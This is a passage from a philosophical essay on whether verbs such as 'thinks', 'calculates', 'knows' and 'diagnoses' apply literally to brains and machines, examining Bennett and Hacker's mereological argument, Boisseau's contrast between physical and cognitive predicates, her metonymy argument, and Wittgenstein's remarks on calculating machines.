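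What the error is called makes little difference. Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, agrees with Searle that ascribing thought to the brain is a category mistake, and thinks it is still an error under that name. He argues that one can reach the same conclusion without Wittgenstein, from P. F. Strawson's view that a person is a single thing to which we ascribe both physical and mental properties. On this view, the subject of both "I am happy" and "I am thin" is the person, not the brain.

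Searle's deeper objection is that Bennett and Hacker confuse the rules for using a word with the facts that the word describes. We may tell from a man's groans that he is in pain, but the pain is distinct from the groans. So the fact that brains can't groan doesn't show that conscious states don't exist in brains. Searle thinks that consciousness occurs in the brain as digestion occurs in the stomach.

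Bennett and Hacker agree that where something happens is a separate question from who does it, but they reject Searle's answer. They argue that people think wherever they are, for example in the library, and that scientists who study the cortex discover what goes on there while people think. A surgeon can see digestion by opening a stomach, but on their view we see thinking by watching someone such as a chess player.

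Sage finds this argument laughable, since many processes are hard to see. He says people would once have found it absurd that the heart pumps blood, and that it took empirical research to show that it does. His objection is fair against any test that relies on the naked eye. But the heart is a weaker example, because anyone who understands "pump" knows what it would mean for the heart to be one, so the discovery required no change in the word's meaning. The dispute over "The brain thinks" is about what it would mean for the sentence to be true.

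### Whether behaviour belongs to the meaning

Bennett and Hacker's case rests on the premise that it makes sense to ascribe a psychological attribute to something only if it makes sense to describe that thing as behaving in a way that exhibits the attribute. This is weaker than behaviourism, the theory that pain, for example, is nothing more than pain behaviour or a tendency towards it. Section 281 opens with somebody accusing Wittgenstein of behaviourism. *Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being* (2024) instead attributes to him the view that pain and pain behaviour are conceptually connected but neither entails the other, so a person can be in pain without showing it, or behave as if in pain without being in pain. Kenny expresses the same view by saying that behaviour is only evidence for mental life, but that its being evidence is part of what the mental words mean.

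The weaker premise avoids Searle's charge of confusing groans with pain. Humphries gives the example of reciting the alphabet in one's head, which involves no behaviour. The person could have recited it aloud, which is all the premise requires.

Bennett and Hacker have a good argument that something other than a measured correlation connects the word "pain" with what people do and say. Before a neuroscientist can discover which brain states go with pain, she has to know when her subjects are in pain, and at the start she can't find that out from their brain states. We also learn the word from behavior, such as crying over a scraped knee.

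How people learn a word need not limit where it applies. Children learn "hot" from stoves and bathwater, and astronomers use it in the same sense of the centre of the sun, which nobody could touch. "Believes" might spread in the same way from people to things that can't behave, if scientists discovered what makes it true that a person believes something and then found the same thing elsewhere. Bennett and Hacker would answer that physicists have thermometers and a theory that connects the bathwater to the sun, and that nothing comparable exists for belief. That may well be true, but it concerns the present state of science rather than the meaning of the word.

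Bennett and Hacker draw a sharp line between questions of meaning and questions of fact. Humphries thinks the most serious difficulty is that, if W. V. Quine was right that no such line exists, science can change which subjects a verb allows. He finds Bennett and Hacker's arguments stronger than Searle's, but worries that their line would end inquiry into the mind.

The premise is also more convincing for some verbs than for others. It is hard to say what pain would be in something that couldn't, even in principle, wince, complain or pull away. But the outward sign of having calculated a product may be only the right figure on a piece of paper, which a great many things can produce.

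### A computer is not a part of anyone

A brain is part of a human being, but a robot or a desktop computer isn't part of anyone. So the part-and-whole argument, however strong it is against the brain, doesn't apply to machines, as Bennett and Hacker acknowledge. They hold that attributing psychological properties to a computer is a mistake, but not a mereological one. Someone who takes the brain to be a computer and then attributes thoughts to it makes two mistakes.

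The objection that a verb applies to a whole and not to its parts assumes that the verb is true of the whole. If someone objects that a processor chip doesn't calculate because only the complete computer does, they concede that the computer calculates. Likewise, someone who says that a clock's fusee doesn't keep time normally assumes that the clock does.

The requirement about behaviour does apply to machines, and they meet it much better than brains do. Suppose a household robot's camera picks up the cat running under the sofa. The robot rolls across the room, tilts its camera to look underneath, and moves on to the armchair when it doesn't find the cat. It has done most of what Bennett and Hacker said a toddler can do and a piece of cortex can't. A chat assistant can't point at things, but it makes statements and answers questions, which were also on their list. If suitable behaviour is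 enough to make something a possible subject of "thinks", some machines already seem to qualify.

This may be why Wittgenstein and Turing are closer than their conclusions suggest. *Between Wittgenstein and Turing* (2025) notes that Turing argued that thinking machines are possible and Wittgenstein concluded the opposite, yet the two seem to agree on how we should attribute thinking. In the approach the chapter draws from them, we first ask under what conditions we would say that something is thinking, and only then what processes it needs. The chapter then considers robots designed on the theory that cognition isn't mainly the processing of internal representations.

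An opponent can reply that the robot resembles a toddler only superficially, and that something must do much more than search for a cat once before it "resembles a living human being". Kenny's version of the charge takes this form. The homunculus fallacy, as he described it, consists in applying human words to things that are not human-like *enough*, so it covers electrical systems as well as brains. It can therefore apply to a whole machine, but only after someone has said how much likeness is enough and in what respects. Carrie Figdor, who thinks such verbs apply literally even to neurons, would not accept a human standard.

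Bennett and Hacker say that to calculate literally, one must grasp a range of concepts, know and follow many rules, and understand the operations, and that computers cannot do this. They support the claim mainly by comparing computers with slide rules and filing cabinets, which help people to calculate and remember without doing either. This comparison relies on what computers are for rather than on how they behave, and it differs from the argument about the brain, which relied on the brain being part of a larger whole. Boisseau similarly replaces the relation between part and whole with the relation between a tool and its user.

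## The contrast between physical and cognitive predicates

In everyday English, people say that aeroplanes fly, dishwashers wash dishes and calculators calculate. Boisseau accepts that aeroplanes literally fly and dishwashers literally wash, but denies that calculators literally calculate.

She classes "flies" and "washes the dishes" as physical predicates, which describe a movement or a material result, and "calculates" and "knows" as cognitive predicates, which describe an exercise or state of the intellect. She also calls the two classes "natural" and "intellectual". In her view, a physical predicate can be literally true of a machine in the same way that it is true of a person, but a cognitive predicate is literally true only of human agents.

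The claim that a dishwasher washes dishes assumes that things other than people can act. If only people act, somebody washes the dishes by using the dishwasher. Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, rejects the idea that all action is human action and thinks it a mistake to equate being active with acting voluntarily. Acid that eats into a coin is active and the coin is passive, though neither has any choice. Alvarez, in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, likewise treats human agency as a special case of something found throughout nature, in inanimate as well as living things. If they are right, Boisseau can say that the dishwasher does the washing without crediting it with a will.

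### Being able not to fly

Machines and animals differ in how they come to act. An aeroplane moving down a runway with the right flap setting, full thrust and enough speed must take off. A gull on the same runway, in the same wind, can fly or stay where it is. Kenny and several later philosophers call an ability like the gull's a two-way power, because its owner can exercise it or not. The aeroplane has a one-way power, which operates whenever the conditions are right.

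The distinction has its roots in Aristotle, who says in the *Metaphysics* that when something with a non-rational power meets something it can affect, under suitable conditions, the first must act and the second must undergo the change. Fire next to dry straw burns it. Rational powers can't work automatically like this, because each of them can produce contrary effects. A doctor's knowledge enables her to make people ill as well as to cure them, and if it worked automatically, it would have to do both at once. Something else must therefore determine which effect occurs, and Aristotle says that this is desire or will.

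*Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) argues that Aristotle recognized no single power to act or refrain. Curing and harming are both things a doctor can do, whereas a gull that stays on the ground is simply not flying. The philosopher Helen Steward had found such a power in the passage just described and extended it to animals, partly because W. D. Ross's English translation says that "the animal" does whatever it decisively desires. The article replies that the Greek sentence contains no such noun, and that Aristotle allows choice only to adult humans. If so, he would not have credited the gull with a rational power, and the comparison between gull and aeroplane comes from his modern followers.

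Kim Frost raised a difficulty for their version. If a single description covers both the gull's flying and its staying put, the gull seems to have an ordinary one-way power. If none does, it seems to have two powers, one to fly and one to refrain. In *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, Steward discusses the same worry about crying and refraining from crying. She grants that having both abilities might still matter to free agency, even if they are separate. The comparison here holds however we count the gull's powers, since the aeroplane can't refrain from flying.

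An aeroplane literally flies, just as a gull does, even though it has no power to refrain from flying. So the lack of that power doesn't by itself prevent a predicate from being literally true of a machine. Anyone who thinks that it prevents a calculator from calculating has to argue that "calculate", unlike "fly", applies only to things that can refrain.

It is also hard to say what the machine lacks. Aristotle holds that someone with a rational power must use it when they decisively desire to and the circumstances are right. Desire then looks like one more condition, alongside the circumstances. Suppose an engineer programs an autopilot to abandon a landing whenever the crosswind exceeds a certain speed. A defender of the contrast has to explain why this limit isn't a rudimentary desire. The obvious explanation is that nothing matters to the autopilot, so the limit reflects what the airline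 wants. But that explanation relies on a view about desire rather than on the difference between one-way and two-way powers.

### Submarines and aeroplanes

Such disputes may be only about words. In November 1984, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told a conference in Austin, Texas, that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". The lecture, *The threats to computing science*, is mostly about the difficulty of programming and people's inflated expectations of computers. Dijkstra mentions thinking machines only as an example of how confusing the founders of the subject had been, and he doesn't argue for the comparison.

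Everybody agrees that a submarine drives itself through the water with a propeller. English speakers reserve "swim" for things that move with their limbs or bodies, but Russian has a verb, *plavat'*, that covers both swimmers and ships. An English speaker who learns Russian doesn't discover anything new about submarines. Boisseau's view also needs to be stated carefully, because "swim" seems as physical as "fly", yet in English it isn't true of submarines. Physical predicates *can* be literally true of machines, but we still have to look at what each verb means.

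The linguist Noam Chomsky compares asking whether a computer is playing chess, doing long division or translating Chinese to asking whether robots can murder or aeroplanes can fly. He adds that we could also ask whether people can fly, since the best chicken reportedly flies only about ten times as far as the best Olympic long jumper. He calls these "questions of decision, not fact", because we have to decide whether to extend an ordinary word metaphorically.

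Chomsky therefore treats long division and flying alike and rejects Boisseau's contrast, though not for a literalist's reasons. He is more convincing about the athlete than about the aeroplane. "Fly" may once have been a metaphor for what aeroplanes do, but by the usual tests it now has the same sense for aeroplanes and geese. Once speakers have settled what a word means, whether it applies is a matter of fact, and somebody who said today that aeroplanes don't fly would be wrong.

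Chomsky attributes his view to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion. *Chomsky's misreading of Turing* (2013), a blog post, objects that Turing obviously cared a great deal about thinking machines. He did, but he could still think the question was badly framed. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport (2026) sides with Turing and argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent.

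Turing predicted a change in usage and a change in opinion without distinguishing them. People could start using "think" more loosely without learning anything about machines. But if they changed their minds because they had learned more about machines or about thinking, the change would be more than a decision about words.

The comparison with submarines works because people already agree on every relevant fact about them. They nearly do for a pocket calculator, so an argument over whether it "does long division" can easily look like an argument about words. "Murder", which is on Chomsky's list, is different because whether a robot murdered somebody depends partly on whether it meant to kill him, and we can't settle that by using the word more broadly. "Think" is like "murder" in this respect if its ordinary sense requires something further of the thinker, such as understanding what the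 figures stand for. People could still decide to call calculators thinkers, but that would give the word a new meaning and leave the original question unanswered. Dijkstra doesn't seem to have considered the choice of words entirely free, since in the same lecture he accuses a company that advertised "Thought Processors" of misleading the public.

### Four ways to draw the line

To apply Boisseau's contrast to a new verb, we need a way to tell which class the verb belongs to. At least four criteria are plausible.

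We could call a predicate cognitive if no movement or material result settles whether it is true. If a machine's hot water has left greasy plates clean, that is enough for the machine to have washed them. But a small child who copies her brother's moves may push the same pieces to the same squares without playing chess.

We could instead ask whether there is a standard for doing an activity correctly or incorrectly. Calculating meets this criterion because it follows a rule, so answering 381 to 17 times 23 is a mistake. A dishwasher can leave a plate dirty, but that isn't a mistake in the same sense.

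Alternatively, a predicate may be cognitive if it is true only of those who take part in a human practice. Boisseau (2025) argues for a similar view of speech in her doctoral thesis, *Le Moulin à parole*. She holds that genuine speech has a point, requires the speaker to follow a convention and is intentional, so nobody can speak without knowing it. A loudspeaker can produce the right sounds without meeting any of these conditions, and Boisseau concludes that machines don't speak at all.

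We could also require the power to refrain. Ann can decline to work out a sum, but a working calculator can't decline when she presses the equals key. This requirement may be connected to the one about practices. In *Determinism and Mind*, Kenny asks whether autonomy is essential to a language user, which is close to asking whether a language user must be able to refrain from speaking.

The table applies the four criteria to twelve verbs. "Yes" means the verb counts as cognitive by that criterion, "unclear" means ordinary usage gives no firm answer, and "disputed" means the answer depends on what one already believes about machines. Several entries are debatable.

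| Predicate | Material result doesn't fix it | Correct or incorrect by a standard | Requires a human practice | Requires the power to refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| washes the dishes | no | no | no | no |
| prints a page | no | yes | no | no |
| weighs a parcel | unclear | yes | unclear | no |
| sorts coins by size | no | yes | no | no |
| detects smoke | unclear | yes | no | no |
| records a concert | unclear | yes | unclear | no |
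| remembers a face | yes | yes | no | no |
| translates a letter | yes | yes | yes | disputed |
| plays chess | yes | yes | yes | disputed |
| signs a contract | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| pays the rent | yes | yes | yes | no |
| sees a cat | yes | no | no | no |

Of the activities here, only washing is physical by every criterion, and only signing is cognitive by every criterion. Yet signing a contract takes far less intellect than translating a letter.

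The trouble with relying on a standard is that simple machines can meet or miss one. A coin sorter makes an error when it drops a ten-pence piece into the tube for fifties, a printer can misprint a word, and a smoke detector can give a false alarm. People set these standards and judge the machines by them, and nobody supposes that a coin sorter needs an intellect to sort coins correctly.

Material results are also less clear-cut than the example of the plates suggests. A loose wire can set off a smoke detector just as a fire would, so the noise alone doesn't settle whether the device detected smoke. The noise and its cause together do settle it, and both are physical. Weighing sometimes depends on agreed units, as a reading of 400 grams does, but a balance can tip towards the heavier of two stones without them.

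Paying raises a different problem. Coins that cross a counter may be a payment, a loan or a gift, and only law and custom determine which. So no material result settles whether somebody has paid, and paying requires a human practice as surely as chess does. But it isn't an exercise of the intellect, since a tenant can pay the rent by having a bank's computer send it while the tenant is asleep.

The reason for denying that the computer pays the rent is that it owes nothing and owns nothing, not that it lacks an intellect. So even if the tenant pays and the computer is only the means, this doesn't confirm Boisseau's view. Similarly, when a machine writes an official's signature with a pen, the official who authorized it is the one who signs. A predicate that is true of a machine only through its connection with a person therefore need not be cognitive.

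Seeing is psychological, and Wittgenstein lists it among the things we can say only of living human beings and what resembles them. But seeing doesn't involve following a rule. A hawk sees without having joined any human practice, and someone who looks straight at a cat in good light can't help seeing it. If seeing is cognitive, then some cognitive predicates are literally true of hawks, and Boisseau can't restrict the whole class to human agents. If seeing belongs to the senses and not the intellect, and so isn't cognitive, it is hard to classify, since it doesn't seem to be physical in the way that washing is. Remembering raises the same question about animals, because a dog can remember where it buried a bone.

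Requiring the power to refrain has an even more awkward result, because it excludes "knows" and "understands", which are among the main examples of cognitive predicates. Ann can't decide to stop knowing that 17 times 23 is 391, or refrain from understanding a remark she overhears in her own language. A defender could reply that knowledge is an ability, as Bennett and Hacker hold, and that Ann can choose whether to use it, for example by keeping the answer to herself. For chess and translation, the requirement comes too close to assuming what it should prove, since saying that only a being that could have declined the game really plays chess already rules out chess computers.

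### Repairing the contrast

These cases are a serious problem for the view that every predicate is either physical or cognitive. If some predicates are neither, we can't argue that a verb must be cognitive, and so can't literally apply to a machine, just because it isn't physical.

The simplest repair is to give up the claim that every predicate is either physical or cognitive. A defender could put "pays" and "signs" in a class of institutional predicates and "sees" in a class of sensory ones, and keep "cognitive" for verbs such as "calculates", "translates" and "knows". Boisseau's view of calculators doesn't depend on how we interpret statements about paying rent. But she would need a separate argument for each new class, and a literalist could try to move some of her main examples out of the cognitive class.

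It also helps to classify whole predicates instead of single verbs. "Weighs" and "sorts" seem both physical and cognitive only because we have left out what the subject weighs or sorts, and by what measure. "Weighs a parcel" and "sorts coins by size" are physical predicates that apply to machines, while "weighs the evidence" and "sorts manuscripts by merit" are cognitive predicates that apply to a judge or an editor. This doesn't help with "pays the rent" or "sees a cat", which are already complete.

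A more ambitious repair distinguishes conforming to a standard from being guided by it. The coin sorter conforms to a standard its makers had in mind, whereas a translator has to be guided by what the letter means, and can give that as her reason for choosing one word over another. We could then call an activity cognitive if nobody can do it without being guided by its standard. Translation and chess would count as cognitive, but sorting coins, paying by standing order and seeing would not. "Knows" would still need separate treatment, because knowing is a state, not an activity.

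This last proposal comes closest to what Boisseau needs, but a literalist about calculators won't grant that calculating belongs in the class. The literalist thinks a device calculates if it reliably goes through steps that lead from the numbers to the right result, whether or not the rule guides it the way it guides Ann. So the improved contrast can't be used as a premise against him until someone shows, from what calculating is, that conforming to the rule isn't enough to calculate.

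## The argument that cognitive predicates reach machines only by metonymy

A coin sorter can sort coins correctly without intellect, so the fact that calculating has a standard of correctness doesn't explain why a calculator couldn't calculate. Someone who thinks it can't has to say what else acting under a standard requires. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein usually look for the answer in shared practices, and Boisseau works in this tradition. She first presented her argument at a British Wittgenstein Society conference in London on 29 July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

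### From shared norms to metonymy

One can reconstruct Boisseau's reasoning in seven steps:

1. Intellectual acts answer to norms, so whoever performs one can get it right or wrong.
2. These norms exist only in institutions and practices that people share.
3. Only someone who takes part in a practice can perform the intellectual acts that belong to it.
4. Machines take no part in these practices, although people who do take part use them.
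5. So cognitive predicates are never literally true of machines.
6. Yet sentences such as "The calculator worked out the sum" make sense, and people find them useful.
7. They make sense because speakers transfer the user's act to the tool.

The fifth step and the idea of a derivative attribution are Boisseau's own. The first four steps are the reasons a Wittgensteinian would most naturally give for both. These four steps also fit the abstract of her thesis in Aix-Marseille Université's *Soutenance de thèse de BOISSEAU Éloïse* (2025), where following a convention is one of her conditions for genuine speech.

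A doctor who diagnoses measles is wrong if the patient has rubella, and a colleague can ask her what she based the diagnosis on. If nobody had ever classified illnesses or taught others to recognize them, a person who looked at a rash and said "measles" would not have made a diagnosis, correct or incorrect. Wittgenstein makes a similar point in section 199 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he says that following a rule, making a report and playing chess are customs or institutions, and that there couldn't have been just one occasion on which just one person followed a rule.

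This argument doesn't require anything mysterious to happen in the doctor's head. Nyiri's *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness* quotes a notebook entry of June 1930 in which Wittgenstein wrote, "Thinking is the use of symbols". A few pages later Wittgenstein added that thought must be quite pedestrian. If he was right, we can't rule out that a machine thinks just because its workings are ordinary. We have to ask whether the machine uses symbols or people use the machine to handle theirs.

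Philosophers disagree about the second step. Saul Kripke reads Wittgenstein as holding that someone can follow a rule correctly or incorrectly only as a member of a community. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied that a rule requires a regular practice, which a castaway could keep up alone. He might cut a notch for each day, notice that he had missed one, and correct the tally. If Baker and Hacker are right, being outside a community isn't enough to disqualify a machine. A defender of the argument would then have to say that the machine, unlike the castaway, has no practice of its own.

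The argument depends mostly on its third step. Judges mark a dressage horse by a detailed rule book, and the horse really performs the movements without knowing the rules. So the second step alone doesn't show that only participants can do what the norms cover. The defender must add that the norm has to guide whoever performs an intellectual act. A literalist accepts this more readily for diagnosing than for calculating.

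Gardavski's *Wittgenstein and LaMDA* offers some support for the third step, arguing that human beings find their criteria of meaning in the activity of using language, whereas an AI system operates according to its logical base. For example, if a pupil writes "there" but means "their", a teacher marks it wrong because of what the pupil meant, while a simple spelling checker accepts it because the word is on its list. But this contrast describes the teacher by her activity and the checker by its mechanism. The teacher also has a mechanism, in her brain, and the checker also has a place in the activity of correcting essays, so the contrast helps the argument only if there is a reason to describe the two differently.

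The fourth step claims that machines take no part in the practice and that participants use them. Only the first claim excludes machines, because a person can be used by someone and still perform an intellectual act. When a minister uses an interpreter to talk to an ambassador, the interpreter literally translates. According to the argument, a machine's translating belongs to somebody else only because the machine takes no part in the practice. The second claim supplies the connection on which the metonymy relies.

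### The metonymical trap

Boisseau describes a "metonymical trap" in which people forget that a cognitive predicate is only derivatively true of a machine, and so take the machine to be the one who acts. Applying the predicate to a machine for convenience isn't itself a mistake, but it gradually becomes one, as an imaginary skin clinic can illustrate.

Dr Osei photographs a patient's mole and runs the picture through a program that rates how suspicious the mole looks. The score is low, and she tells a colleague, "The software says it's harmless." Both doctors know that she made the diagnosis and that the score was one of her reasons, so at this point the phrase works like "The clock says ten".

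The clinic then prints a leaflet with the sentence "Our system diagnoses skin cancer in seconds." The author may still mean that the clinic's doctors diagnose skin cancer with the system's help. But the sentence no longer mentions them, and a reader who has never met Dr Osei has no reason to think it refers to her.

A patient who reads the leaflet draws conclusions that would be reasonable about a doctor. He assumes that the system took into account how much his mole has grown since the spring, because anyone who diagnosed it would have asked, but the program processed only a single photograph. Dr Osei was just using shorthand, and the patient has formed a belief about the machine from it.

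People end up treating the system as somebody who acts. When the mole turns out to be malignant, the patient wants to know why the system decided to send him home, even though Dr Osei made that decision.

Boisseau has criticized the presentation of AI systems as capable of "making decisions" and "issuing diagnoses". In a talk at the Collège de France, she connected such descriptions with how questions about deferring to human experts now seem to extend to machines. Her paper *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), which PhilPeople summarizes, disputes the argument that a layperson can trust human experts and AI systems blindly because both are "black boxes" to a layperson. The patient might reason this way if he decided that he may as well rely on the program because he can't follow a dermatologist's reasoning either.

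The trap resembles the mereological fallacy, which Boisseau describes as a mistaken attribution that can lead to bad reasoning. But someone who says the software diagnosed the mole may not have made a mistake. One way to find out is to put the doctor back into the sentence. "Dr Osei diagnosed the mole with the software" gives the patient no reason to think the software asked itself anything about the spring.

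Two things in this story could happen without the trap. The clinic might compare the program's record with Dr Osei's before deciding how far to rely on its scores, without anyone taking the program for a colleague, just as a nurse can compare a thermometer with her own hand. And the patient could make the same mistake about the spring with a human locum who hadn't read his notes. A literalist would say that the system did diagnose the mole, on poor evidence, and that the patient was wrong only about what the evidence was. The story therefore shows how the trap works if the argument's fifth step is correct, but it doesn't help establish that step.

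### Animals and infants

Andler (2023) opens *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* with an anecdote about a pregnant dolphin who signals to the young woman studying her that the woman is pregnant too. He asks readers to accept the anecdote for the sake of his introduction, and presents it as an example of natural intelligence. If the anecdote is true, the dolphin apparently knew that the woman was pregnant before the woman herself did.

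The anecdote may be false, but more ordinary examples will do. A dog knows where it buried a bone, and a ten-month-old baby knows that her toy is under the cloth where she saw her father put it. Neither takes part in a practice of making claims and giving reasons. If they literally know these things, knowledge doesn't require taking part in such a practice, and the dog's case shows that knowledge isn't confined to human beings. Boisseau is concerned with machines, so she may not have meant to deny that dogs know anything. But the second and third steps of the argument would exclude the dog for the same reason they exclude the calculator.

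A defender could insist that these attributions are derivative too, but this is hard to believe about the baby, and metonymy explains her case particularly poorly because nobody is using her as a tool. The defender could point out instead that adults are already bringing her into their practices, but she already knows where the toy is, whatever she may learn later, and this reply doesn't explain the attribution to the dog.

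A much better reply limits the argument to knowledge whose content depends on a practice. Wittgenstein remarks that a dog can believe its master is at the door, and then asks whether it can also believe he will come the day after tomorrow. A belief about the day after tomorrow seems to require some grasp of how people count days. Similarly, nobody could know that the rent is due on Friday without having learned to use a calendar, or that 17 times 23 is 391 without having learned to multiply. On this version of the argument, a dog can know where its bone is, but only human beings, at least among the animals we are familiar with, can know sums and dates.

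This reply saves the argument in the case of calculators, whose "knowledge" is arithmetical, but it doesn't cover many other things people say about machines. If a robot vacuum cleaner has mapped a flat and always stops short of the stairs, its owner may say that it knows where the stairs are. A rat can know this without belonging to any human institution, so not belonging to one can't be what prevents the vacuum cleaner from knowing it.

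Boisseau would need a different reason to exclude the vacuum cleaner. She might say that the rat has needs and avoids the stairs for its own sake, while falling makes no difference to the vacuum cleaner. She holds in the Aix-Marseille Université abstract of her thesis that most speech requires desires and goals of one's own, which suggests a reason of this kind. Such a reason also fits Wittgenstein's remark that we ascribe sensations and sight only to living human beings and what resembles them.

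But this second reason concerns what it is to be alive, not norms and practices, and it also applies to many animals. The claim that cognitive predicates apply literally *only to human agents* therefore fails if "knows" is one of them. It may still hold for "calculates" and "diagnoses", and a defender could argue separately that knowing anything requires being alive.

### Who can take part in a practice

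The word "practice" might already assume the conclusion. If it means something that human beings do together, then no machine takes part in a practice, but that means only that machines aren't human.

The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro uses the term "mimicry trap" for a pattern of reasoning in which people assume that a certain kind of being can't be intelligent. When it does something that would ordinarily count as evidence of intelligence, they admit the performance but dismiss it as evidence by calling it imitation, simulation or surface patterning. He finds this pattern in the eighteenth-century reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston, and in present debates about language models. He also finds it in research on animals, where "anthropodenial" means refusing to recognize traits that animals share with people.

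Gilestro's objection would be decisive against someone willing to reclassify anything a machine might do. It is weaker against someone who defines beforehand what it is to take part in a practice, without mentioning human beings. Several such definitions are possible, but they differ on who qualifies.

One could require participants to accept and offer corrections. Apprentices do both, but chat assistants at least appear to as well. One could require participants to care whether they get things right. This would probably exclude today's machines, but it might also exclude a bored clerk who adds up columns without caring about the totals. Or one could require participants to be answerable for what they do, so that others can hold them to their word and they can lose their standing. An accountant meets this requirement because she may lose her licence if she signs false accounts, and her spreadsheet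 does not meet it. But the requirement would also exclude babies and include companies.

Answerability seems to me the most promising of the three, but the main point holds for any of them. If a definition of taking part isn't circular, nothing guarantees that all human beings, and only human beings, will satisfy it.

Boisseau rejects the charge of chauvinism, which the Aix-Marseille Université abstract calls unfounded. The best reason to agree with her is that the same conditions also exclude people in some cases. A tourist who reads a Finnish sentence aloud from a card without understanding it hasn't claimed that the sentence is true. Someone who copies out a proof in a notation she can't read hasn't proved anything. We can say this without denying these people's intelligence, because asserting and proving take more than producing the right sounds or marks. Wheatley's case is different,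 because she met any fair standard for writing poetry and her detractors misapplied theirs.

This is a good reply as long as a machine could conceivably meet the condition. If the defender answers every imagined improvement by saying that the machine still only *seems* to take part, Gilestro's objection applies again.

### Present machines or all machines

It is not yet clear whether the argument excludes machines because of what words mean or because of what machines are like. Boisseau seems to intend the first, since she doesn't limit her conclusion to particular machines or to a particular time. But the third and fourth steps are different sorts of claim. Only married people can get divorced because of what "divorced" means, but a certain man's being unmarried is a fact about him that he could change. Similarly, it may be a matter of meaning that only participants in a practice can make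 a diagnosis, but whether a certain machine takes part in medicine looks like a question of fact.

A defender can make the whole argument conceptual by defining a machine as something that people use as a tool and that has no standing of its own. No machine in this sense could take part in a practice. The definition protects the conclusion from counterexamples, but it also means that we can't tell whether the conclusion applies to something just from how it was manufactured. If engineers built an artificial doctor that other doctors trained, consulted and held responsible, it wouldn't be a machine in this sense, and the argument wouldn't apply to it.

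I think the argument is stronger when its fourth step is a factual claim. This leaves open the possibility that something people built might one day literally diagnose an illness, but there is still a reason to deny that Dr Osei's program does so. Evidence can also bear on the argument. If a system works for long periods without a user's direction, that is some evidence against the claim that people merely use it, though working alone is far from being answerable for the result.

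Wittgenstein's wording favours this version, since "what resembles a living human being" does not restrict how the resemblance might come about. But "only human agents" then describes only who takes part at present.

### Metaphor, loose talk and plain falsehood

Even if no machine literally knows anything, it doesn't follow that people who say that a machine knows something are speaking metonymically. They may be using a metaphor, talking loosely or saying something false.

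A follow-up question can help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a driver says, "The satnav knows the way," and her passenger asks whether it really does. If she was speaking metonymically, she should answer with a claim about people, such as that whoever mapped the roads knows the way. If she was speaking loosely, she should answer with a weaker claim about the device. She might admit that it only stores a map and finds the shortest route, just as someone who calls the fridge empty will admit that there is some mustard in it. If she was speaking metaphorically, she might explain that the satnav gives directions like somebody who grew up in the area. If she meant it literally, she can just say yes. I suspect few drivers would mention the people who mapped the roads.

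The most developed alternative to metonymy is a theory of metaphor. *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language*, a manuscript summarized in *Philosophy-of-Ai 3*, argues that words such as "understanding" and "reasoning" apply to language models as metaphors that carry over inferences, and so are neither literally true nor merely loose talk. If we learn that Ann understands long division, we expect her to solve new problems and notice other people's mistakes. When we say that a language model understands long division, we expect the same of it, and some of these expectations may hold while others fail. The manuscript proposes to test them with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal processes by which a model produces its output. It also holds that speakers adopt such metaphors because they need them, and that a metaphor may eventually become conventional.

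We can't infer what a thing can do from a metonymic description of it. From "The ham sandwich wants his bill" we learn nothing about the sandwich's abilities. So if people who say that the satnav knows the way also expect it to cope with a closed road, they are relying on more than its connection with somebody who knows. Metonymy can explain why it makes sense to point a person to the satnav, but not that expectation.

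Metonymy also requires someone of whom the predicate is literally true, and there isn't always one. Suppose a chess program announces a forced win in forty moves that neither its user nor its programmers can find. "The program has seen a win" can't be metonymy for what these people have seen, because none of them has seen the win. A defender might again appeal to a possible person, here a sufficiently patient player, but it would be simpler to call the sentence a metaphor.

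The trap creates a further difficulty for the seventh step. The patient who believes that the system diagnosed his mole has forgotten about Dr Osei, so he isn't transferring her act to her tool. He means the sentence literally, and on Boisseau's view what he says is false. The claim that cognitive predicates reach machines *only* by metonymy therefore can't be true of what every speaker means. Boisseau would do better to claim that such sentences can be true only by metonymy, though even this is too strong if some of them are apt metaphors.

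The denial of literal truth doesn't depend on metonymy, so someone could accept the first five steps and reject the seventh. But then people could be misled in more than one way, since a metonymy can make them forget who the user is and a metaphor can make them overestimate the likeness. If the patient is told that Dr Osei made the diagnosis, he will know whom to ask about being sent home. He may still believe that the program judged the photograph as she would have, and to correct that belief he would have to learn how the program arrived at its score.

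## Does a pocket calculator calculate?

Since a pocket calculator's workings are no mystery, people who disagree about whether it calculates must disagree about what calculating is.

### Keys pressed by chance

In part V of his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines one that came into existence by accident. Somebody presses its keys by chance, or an animal walks over them, and the machine works out 25 × 20. Nobody built it for arithmetic or wanted to know the product, and perhaps nobody reads the result.

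Wittgenstein remarks, without answering yes or no, that the signs of mathematics must also appear "in mufti", or civilian clothes. People use numerals to count apples and share out wages as well as to do sums, and he thinks this use outside mathematics gives the signs their meaning and turns a game with signs into mathematics. The accidental machine's "500" has no such use, so it seems more like a pattern the wind has left in sand.

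The comparison with sand is slightly unfair, because the machine would also have produced the right figure if the animal had trodden on other keys, whereas the wind won't draw "600" when someone needs 25 × 24. A literalist can say that calculating requires only this reliability, and that the machine's origin doesn't matter, just as a sharp stone cuts whatever its origin. Even Wittgenstein, when he sets up the example, writes that the machine calculates the product.

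His followers would reply that this ignores the difference between producing the right numeral and following a rule. Suppose Ann multiplies 17 by 23, gets 381, checks her working and crosses the answer out. For her, the rule determines the answer, so 381 is a mistake even though it is what she got. A calculator with a faulty circuit shows 381 until a person notices. Engineers could add a second circuit that repeats the multiplication and blanks the display if the results differ, but that circuit would only compare two figures. The literalist may answer that Ann also checks her work by repeating the sum and comparing the results. But she can also explain that 381 is wrong because she carried one instead of two when she multiplied 7 by 3.

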